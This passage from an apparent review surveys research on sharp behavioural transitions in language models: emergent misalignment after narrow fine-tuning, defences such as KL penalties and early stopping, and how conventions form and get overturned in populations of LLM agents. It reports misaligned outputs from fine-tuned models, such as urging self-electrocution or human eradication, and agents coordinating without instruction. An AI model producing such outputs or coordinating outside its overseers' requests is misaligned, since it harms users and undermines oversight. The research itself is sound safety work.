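A designer can also shift these transitions by changing a model's training data. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, the model learned almost none of their facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above that share, learning increased sharply. The change was also sharp when they measured it by loss, so it didn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

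Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. While the biographies are rare, storing another fact from them lowers the loss less than improving on the web text does. Above the critical share, storing the fact lowers the loss more. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so its critical share is lower. To teach a model a small set of facts, one can therefore raise their share of the mixture or use a larger model, but just training for longer may achieve very little.

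Elhady and colleagues (2025) produced a transition by adding data unrelated to the target language. They took Llama 2, a Meta model that had learned mostly from English, and continued training it on Basque text. Accuracy on Basque tests jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when 20% of the text was English, but never rose sharply when all of it was Basque. The two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well, so the loss could not have shown which one would improve on the tests.

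The version trained without English lost the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, mostly within the first 2,000 steps. Including English text in only the first tenth of training prevented this loss, and the model's Basque still improved later. Rescaling a network's weights a single time hardly affected when it grokked, but here a temporary change at the start of training had a lasting effect.

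## Fine-tuning experiments that shift a language model's behaviour

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a small dataset, to change one thing, such as how it writes code. This tests how precisely a designer can choose a model's behaviour. In 2025 researchers found that a narrow change in training can change a model's behaviour much more broadly.

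### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, including telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humans.

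Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the users in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Experts surveyed about possible results of such experiments had not foreseen it either.

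The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Usually another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

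Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One large model completed that sentence with ending the friendship when fine-tuned on secure code, and with threatening the other person with a gun when fine-tuned on insecure code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open-weight models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs.

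Other training data can misalign much smaller models. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, reckless medical advice made all 12 models they trained on it more misaligned. So the low count for insecure code doesn't mean that most models are immune. But medical advice is a less demanding test of whether a narrow change spreads, because several of the test sentences concern human safety.

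### Sharp changes and order parameters in plain English

Turner and colleagues also looked inside a model to find when it changed. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter was so small that it mainly pushed the network's internal signals in one learned direction. During training, this direction turned sharply within a short period, and the model's behaviour also changed sharply.

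Researchers detect such a turn by comparing the adapter's weights at one step with those a few steps earlier and later. If training moves the weights in a straight line, the earlier and later positions lie in opposite directions from the current one, and the cosine of the angle between these directions is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

A sharp turn in the weights does not show which behaviour has changed. A language model has no obvious order parameter, as a magnet has in its magnetisation. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2024) instead measures how much the model's whole distribution of outputs changes as a setting changes. This method can find a transition that nobody knew to look for, but it does not identify what the transition consists of.

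Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) wrote order parameters in plain English, such as how well an answer agrees with human values or how wordy it is. They used a language model to judge each answer by these descriptions, then calculated how much of the total change in output each order parameter captured.

Suppose, for example, that fine-tuning changes a model's answers like this:

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
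|---|---|---|
| Long and harmless | 90% | 20% |
| Short and harmless | 10% | 60% |
| Long and harmful | 0% | 15% |
| Short and harmful | 0% | 5% |

By one standard measure, half the sum of the absolute differences, the total change is 70 percentage points. The share of long answers falls from 90% to 35%, so length alone captures 55 of the 70 points, or 79%. The share of harmful answers rises from 0% to 20%, so harmfulness captures 20 points, or 29%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because part of the change is counted under both length and harmfulness.

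Schreiber and Goldstein report that in the real experiment, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A small share can still be dangerous. If a model starts answering in French and recommends poison in one answer out of fifty, most of the statistical change is in its language. Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm (the steepness of the loss) would suggest. A developer who watched only the gradient could check for misalignment too early and conclude that the model was safe.

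This delay can be useful. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at intervals during about 40 training steps on insecure code. In one run, the 671-billion-parameter model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 without any clear loss of alignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. This pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of a pass mark, because they compared average scores. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

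Stopping early worked less well with medical advice, where misalignment appeared after 39% of training on average. No model could learn 90% of that task without becoming misaligned. Stopping early can separate the intended change from its side effects only if the model learns the intended change first.

### Narrow and general solutions

A model that learns to give bad medical advice could become harmful only when it discusses medicine, or harmful in general. Both outcomes fit the training examples. In a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why fine-tuning usually makes the model harmful in general.

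They first had to produce the narrow solution. To do this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ × change in answers on other subjects.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change. It is zero when the fine-tuned model gives every possible next word the same probability as the original model did, and it grows as the two models' probabilities move further apart. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

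Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions and found that the general one was more efficient and more stable. It achieved a lower training loss with a smaller change to the model, and its loss rose more slowly when they disturbed the learned weights at random. It also had more influence on predictions for text of the kind used in the model's original training, which suggests that it builds on a distinction the model already used.

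A small calculation shows how training can favour a more efficient change. Suppose that fine-tuning can make a general change of size g and a narrow change of size n to a model, and that the loss is (1 − 2g − n)². The general change counts double because it is more efficient. Starting from zero, g grows twice as fast as n because the loss is twice as steep in that direction. Training ends at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2, where the loss is zero and the general change contributes 80% of the total 2g + n.

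With an added penalty of λg², the only minimum is at g = 0 and n = 1. This solution also fits perfectly, but the total change, √(g² + n²), is 1 instead of 0.45.

If the designer removed the penalty in this example, the model would stay where it was, because the loss is already zero. Real training rarely brings the loss to zero, so a model in the narrow solution can still reduce its loss by moving towards the general one. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, note that in Soligo and colleagues' experiments a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. A designer who continues training on the same advice therefore has to keep the penalty in place.

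This result resembles the free-energy account of training, in which a solution is more probable when more of the parameter settings near it perform about as well. But Soligo and colleagues measured how stable two solutions were, not the height of any barrier between them.

Changing the pace of training doesn't seem to be enough to reach the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the training step size. They found no run that had learned the advice at least as well as another run but was clearly better aligned on other subjects.

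### Penalties, prompts and added data

It also matters where the designer applies the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues tested one that measured the change on the fine-tuning examples themselves. It prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour, because it penalised exactly the change the examples were meant to produce. They compared this with four other methods:

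| Method | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless new tasks | Allows the narrow change | Answers stay coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the fine-tuning data | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Adding an "evil" signal during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Telling the model to be evil during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mixing in random harmless examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
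| Mixing in selected harmless examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third methods supply the bad trait from outside during training, through a signal or instruction that the designer later removes, so training is less likely to build the trait into the weights. But when the researchers trained models by rewarding good results instead of showing them examples, supplying an evil trait sometimes stopped the models from learning the task at all.

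The last method selects harmless answers that misaligned models predict much less well than an aligned model does. For example, an answer with a loss of 1.0 in the aligned model and 1.5 in the misaligned ones, a gap of 50%, is more useful than one with losses of 2.0 and 2.1, a gap of 5%. The researchers also removed refusals, because too many of them made the models' answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues consider none of the methods perfect, but this one shows that a designer can get much closer to a narrow change by choosing the training data carefully.

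### Predicting where misalignment spreads

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) tested whether misalignment follows the subject of the training data or the kind of task. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested the models on all twelve.

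Misalignment spread easily between subjects, but less easily between tasks. A model that learned to tutor badly in medicine, for instance, was likely to tutor badly in finance too. Misalignment did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. A developer who tests a medical adviser only on other medical questions could therefore miss most of the misalignment.

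Zhang and colleagues also predicted how harmful a model's answers to each test question would be after fine-tuning, using its internal response to the question recorded beforehand. Their predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions, which is enough to suggest which questions to check first but not to declare any question safe.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in very different ways, so the rate is a poor order parameter for predicting what a model will do.

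### A test for hysteresis

If aligned and misaligned behaviour were two stable states, as in the double well, a model's behaviour might depend on the order of its training as well as the content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Another series of runs began and ended with safe advice. The two datasets contained 6,000 pairs of answers to the same questions.

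The first results looked like strong hysteresis. Training on risky advice misaligned the model, but about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign it. It then stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. Length could matter because 40 long examples give the model more words to learn from than 40 short ones, but Rao and colleagues did not establish the exact reason.

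They also found no reliable internal sign of the change. In the first phase, the adapter's direction turned sharply at around step 200, as in Turner and colleagues' work, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the direction turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't refute the sharp transition in other models, but it shows that a turn in the adapter's direction can't be used as a general warning of misalignment.

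Even with matched lengths, cycles like these are a weak test for two stable states. Switching from entirely risky to entirely safe data is like tilting the track from one extreme to the other, and the track has only one hollow at each extreme. A better test would be to train an aligned and a misaligned model on the same mixture, with perhaps 10% risky advice, and see whether they stayed different. As with Lake Veluwe, the test would have to last long enough to rule out a slow recovery.

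### Reversion towards earlier training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further. In their theory, each dataset acts as a spring, with stiffness proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the data used to align the model, a small amount of new training should disturb the alignment roughly 10,000 times as much as it disturbs the pretraining.

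Ji and colleagues trained language models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the models getting close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

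In another test, they saved a model at two points during fine-tuning and trained each version on the other's answers. Moving back to the earlier version always gave a lower loss than moving forward to the later one. The losses were 0.159 and 0.202 in one case, but nearly equal in another, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the earlier version's answers may be easier to predict. The theory treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, so it can't explain effects that depend on their order.

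Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, do consider the order. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their theory, where training on one example doesn't affect similar ones, each step changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound), where rebound = −Sa + (1 − S)b.

The drive is the influence of the new training data on the model. The numbers a and b measure how consistent the model's aligned and misaligned answers are, respectively. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, so it is 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.1 if it is equally likely to use any of ten words.

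Suppose S is 0.9, b is 0.1 and the new data favour neither kind of answer, so the drive is zero. If all aligned answers start with the same word, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they start with any of ten words equally often, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, and alignment at first declines about an eleventh as fast. In experiments, models that had learned safety from more varied answers did lose it more slowly, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

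The rebound occurs in both directions. Huang and colleagues misaligned three small models and found that a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misaligned behaviour. Askin and colleagues found that aligned examples from almost any of their twelve combinations reduced misalignment to near zero. Given Rao and colleagues' experience, answer length is an obvious thing to check in such tests.

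Some effect of the earlier training remained, however. Huang and colleagues trained models one way, reversed the change until their scores were close to the original level, then repeated the first training. The longer the first round lasted, the faster the models changed in the last one. Models with the same score can therefore respond differently to the same training. This form of memory affects how fast the model changes but not where it ends up, so it differs from the hysteresis of the double well.

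### Reaching, holding and foreseeing a behavioural state

Designers can often reach a chosen behaviour with surprisingly little training. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so random fluctuations can't carry the model into another state as they can carry the ball out of its hollow. The behaviour changes only if someone trains the model again or gives it an input that brings out something the tests missed.

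*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three practical remedies made misalignment less frequent, but particular prompts could still trigger it, including some entirely harmless ones. Early stopping also had mixed results. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the two large open models they had stopped early behaved much like a model trained on secure code, while the other behaved like a fully misaligned one. A developer cannot tell which kind of model they have from a low misalignment rate on ordinary questions.

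Foresight has improved since the original surprise. Researchers can now say which tasks misalignment is likely to spread to, and why the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. They have mostly learned this by training models and testing them afterwards, and on a limited range of models:

| Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open models | 4 to 671 billion (open models) |
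| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly two versions of Qwen2.5 | 32 billion |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 14 billion |
| Askin and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and OLMo | 7 to 14 billion |
| Ji and colleagues | Llama, Gemma, Qwen and TinyLlama | 0.5 to 13 billion |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama, Gemma and Qwen | 2 to 8 billion |

Most of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, and size seems to affect the results. Larger models tended to become more misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments and reverted faster in Ji and colleagues' experiments. These findings give some support to Hendrycks and Woodside's warning about relying on methods tested only on small models. The safest course is to fine-tune a copy of the actual model, save it often and test each saved version on tasks well outside the training data.

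## Populations of interacting AI agents

Even thorough tests of one model can miss behaviour that appears only when many copies of it interact. Companies already run language models as agents that carry out tasks over many steps and can exchange messages with one another. Researchers have used the naming game to study how such agents come to agree. When people played the game, committed minorities of about 25% overturned conventions.

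### Conventions without a coordinator

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. All the agents in a group used the same language model, and they had ten letters to choose from. The game repeats these steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, the letters in random order and a record of its last five meetings, including both players' choices and the points.
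3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing its partner's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its record and drops the oldest meeting once there are more than five.

The prompt doesn't mention a larger group, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but no reason to seek general agreement. With each of the four models tested, the group still settled on a single letter, and with three of them it did so within 15 rounds. A round has as many meetings as there are agents, so each agent has about 30 meetings in 15 rounds.

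In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. Once one letter gets slightly ahead, agents that choose it match other agents more often and keep using it, so its lead grows until everyone uses it.

The two letters did not have equal chances, although single agents seemed to have no preference. With an empty record, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The bias was in how the model responded to particular records. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that record were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas a model that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time overall,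 and further meetings reinforced M's lead.

Once a group had agreed, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other letter. The critical mass needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. These figures don't isolate the effect of the model. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with records of three meetings, so 2% was a single agent, while 67% was 16 agents out of 24. The critical mass was also higher when the established letter was the one that groups tended to adopt. In Llama 3.1 groups, agreement on the less favored letter collapsed without any committed agents.

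For most models, the minority had 30 rounds to succeed. A smaller minority might have succeeded with more time, as in the simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, so the threshold partly measures how fast a convention changes.

### The effect of group size

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the live model with a table of its responses. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 different records. For each record, they extracted the probability that the model would choose each word. A program can use the complete table, which they call a policy, to simulate thousands of agents by looking up probabilities. The results closely matched those from live models.

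The experiments tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven word pairs from a dataset of social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen the preference that single agents had, reverse it, or create one where there was none. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

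Larger groups were more predictable. In one set of GPT-4o simulations with four group sizes, the favoured word won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of the time, from the smallest group to the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Random variation averages out in larger groups. If 24 agents choose between two words at random, the share choosing one of them typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, the difference is typically about half a percentage point. Early luck can therefore decide the result in a small group, but in a large one even a slight bias in the agents' responses outweighs it.

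In many cases both conventions were stable once established, like the two hollows of the double well. But a large group whose agents all start with empty records always begins in the same basin of attraction, so it settles on the same word each time. A few large Llama groups never agreed, because neither convention was fully stable.

### A mean-field prediction of critical mass

A mean-field theory replaces individual meetings with averages over the whole population. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used one to predict critical mass. Let p be the committed share of the population and xₖ the share of agents that are uncommitted and have record k. In a steady state,

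xₖ = Σ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j) + p Σ xᵢQₖ(i).

The first sum covers meetings between two ordinary agents with records i and j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the agent with record i then has record k. The second sum covers meetings with committed agents, and Qₖ(i) is the corresponding probability. Both probabilities come from the model's policy. To find the critical mass, the researchers start with every ordinary agent's record full of the old word and look for the smallest p at which the new word takes over.

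A simpler game shows why the direction of change matters. In this game, ordinary agents remember only the words of their last three partners and use the majority word. The same kind of calculation as for human groups then gives a critical mass of 11%.

Now suppose that one word is weaker. Agents always use the stronger word when it has a majority, but when the weaker word leads two to one, they use it only some of the time:

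| Use of the weaker word when it leads 2–1 | Critical mass to replace the stronger word | Critical mass to replace the weaker word |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 80% | 15% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 19% | 0.2% |

A moderate bias in one situation makes one convention many times harder to displace than the other. The bias never appears when all the words an agent remembers are the same, so testing agents in a group that has already settled on a convention would miss it.

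Flint and colleagues found even larger differences with names of emotions. In populations using a version of DeepSeek, a committed group of 3% could move the others from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. This critical mass therefore depends on which two conventions are competing as well as on the population. It varied with population size in small groups and became constant in large ones, where the mean-field prediction agreed with simulations. The paper's main security finding is that a convention that withstands direct challenges may still be vulnerable to indirect ones, so testing only direct challenges can overestimate its stability.

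### Four kinds of network

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, published in October, placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks and let them meet only their neighbours. They reused the policies and word pairs from the study of group size. For 10,000 agents, the networks were:

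| Network | Neighbours per agent |
|---|---|
| Fully mixed | 9,999 |
| Very uneven | 4 to 100, average 8.6 |
| Slightly uneven | 4 or more, average 4.8 |
| Even | exactly 4 |

For three of the four models, agreement was fastest in the fully mixed population and slowest on the even network. QwQ groups took up to 12 times as long on the even network as in the fully mixed population, but with 16 neighbours per agent the ratio was never more than 1.8. The fourth model, Llama, showed no consistent pattern.

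The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. One exception was GPT-4o, for which "she" always beat "he" in fully mixed populations of 100,000 but always lost on the even network.

A network can also make agreement possible. Large Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully mixed, but they always did on the even and slightly uneven networks. They failed to agree when everyone's neighbours were reshuffled before each meeting. Agreement therefore depended on agents keeping the same few neighbours, probably because this lets small areas of agreement form and spread.

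### Hubs and critical mass

To measure critical mass, Passaro and colleagues started populations of 10,000 with everyone in agreement. They then looked for the smallest committed share that changed the convention in at least half of 200 runs. On the two uneven networks, they placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random or among the agents with the fewest neighbours. The median results across all models, word pairs and directions of change were:

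| Position of committed agents | Very uneven network | Slightly uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Poorly connected agents | 35% | 15% |

Most of the difference between the three placements comes from how many links the committed agents have. On the very uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 neighbours each, compared with an average of 8.6. They therefore hold 2.5% × 55/8.6, or about 16%, of all link ends, so about 16% of an ordinary agent's meetings are with one of them. Committing 16% of agents at random gives the same exposure. The poorly connected 35% have just over four neighbours each, and so hold about 17% of the link ends. At the median, all three placements therefore reach roughly the same share of meetings, and the size of the committed group matters mainly because it affects that share.

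Results varied widely around the medians. For hubs on the very uneven network, the average committed group required was 9%, three times the median, so some conventions were much harder to overturn than others. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the established convention collapsed without any committed agents. But hubs never required a larger committed group than random placement did in any condition, and random placement never required a larger one than poorly connected agents did.

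### Why fully mixed estimates can overstate robustness

In a fully mixed population, every agent has the same number of neighbours, so testing one can't show that some positions in a real network matter more than others. A developer who measured a critical mass of 16% in such a test might consider a population safe from a committed group of 3%, but 3% could be enough if the group's members were hubs in a real network.

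Networks can also lower the critical mass when committed agents have random positions. These are the medians for the two extremes:

| Model | Convention to overturn | Fully mixed | Even network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Stronger | 29% | 13% |
| Phi-4 | Weaker | 26% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Stronger | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Weaker | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | Stronger | 44% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Weaker | 23% | 7% |
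| Llama 3.1 | Stronger | 24% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 | Weaker | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The even network has no hubs, so the difference must come from repeated meetings with the same neighbours. Suppose 13% of agents are committed. In a fully mixed population, about 13% of each ordinary agent's meetings are with committed agents. On the even network, about 8% of agents have at least two committed neighbours out of four, so they hear the new word in at least half of their meetings. These agents are likely to switch early and can then influence their other neighbours.

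This doesn't work for every model. Critical mass fell steadily from the fully mixed population to the even network in five of the eight cases in the table, but the order reversed for Llama's stronger conventions. Developers therefore can't use a standard factor to correct an estimate from a fully mixed population, and have to test the model on the network they intend to use.

The tests also differ greatly from real work. Agents chose between two words that earned equal rewards, every agent in a population used the same model, and none could give reasons or recognise a previous partner. The policies record the choice a model makes before it writes any reasoning, so a model that reasons first might behave differently. All four models are also much older than the leading systems of October 2026. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents, but the effect of hubs is likely to be more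 general because it depends on exposure.

### Live models that see every opinion

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these limits by querying live models, including GPT-5 Mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, one agent in a group of 50 saw all the others' current opinions and chose which of the two to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward for agreeing.

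Let m be the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. For nearly all the models and pairs, the probability of choosing A closely followed

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here h is the agent's bias towards A, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The same formula describes a magnet in which every atom influences every other, with h as the external magnetic field.

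If β is 2 and the bias towards A, h, is 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided. But if 94% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only about 6% of the time, so the majority for B maintains itself. When β is 2, a majority for B can persist if h is below about 0.27. This limit is 0.43 if β is 3 and only 0.05 if β is 1.2.

By this measure, about 60% of the opinion pairs allowed two stable states for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The theory also correctly distinguished groups that kept an opinion against their bias from groups that returned to the favoured one. In one test, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after they left. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 such agents caused only a temporary change.

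De Marzo and colleagues also found hysteresis when they gradually changed the number of fixed agents, with tipping points close to those predicted. They appear to have allowed each agent only about one update per setting, so the agents' slow adjustment may have widened the gap between the outward and return paths. The finding that a group kept its new opinion after the fixed agents left is better evidence of two stable states.

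They call a group "misaligned" when it supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The result shows that two stable states are not limited to extracted policies or to a game that rewards agreement. It doesn't mean that 60% of topics lead to dangerous behaviour, because some of the pairs were harmless, such as cats and dogs.

Passaro and colleagues also cite an August 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on about 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated in July without being asked to. The incident shows that agents can coordinate outside a designed experiment, but it does not show whether the measured critical masses apply in such settings.

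### What a designer can set and what single-agent tests miss

A designer can choose the model, the network and the size of the group. Replacing the model can change both the convention a group adopts and the effort needed to displace it, so the designer has to repeat tests after an upgrade. Spreading links more evenly reduces the influence of hubs, but a network with few links can slow agreement. Enlarging the group makes the result more predictable but does not improve it, so if agents' responses favour a harmful convention, a larger group will adopt it more reliably.

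Asking one agent for its opinion may reveal none of this. Suppose a second model has a β of 1.2 and an h of 0.33. When the others are evenly divided, it chooses A 69% of the time, as does the model with a β of 2 and an h of 0.2. But a group of the second model always returns to A, while a group of the first can remain with B. To detect the difference in single agents, a tester has to show them a majority.

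A tester can in principle predict the group from one model, as the extracted policies show, but has to test the model's response to every record an agent might have. With two words and five meetings, there are 1,365 possible records. With ten words, there are about 10 billion, and agents that exchange free text have far more. Beyond very simple games, developers therefore have to test whole groups, at the size and on the network they intend to use.
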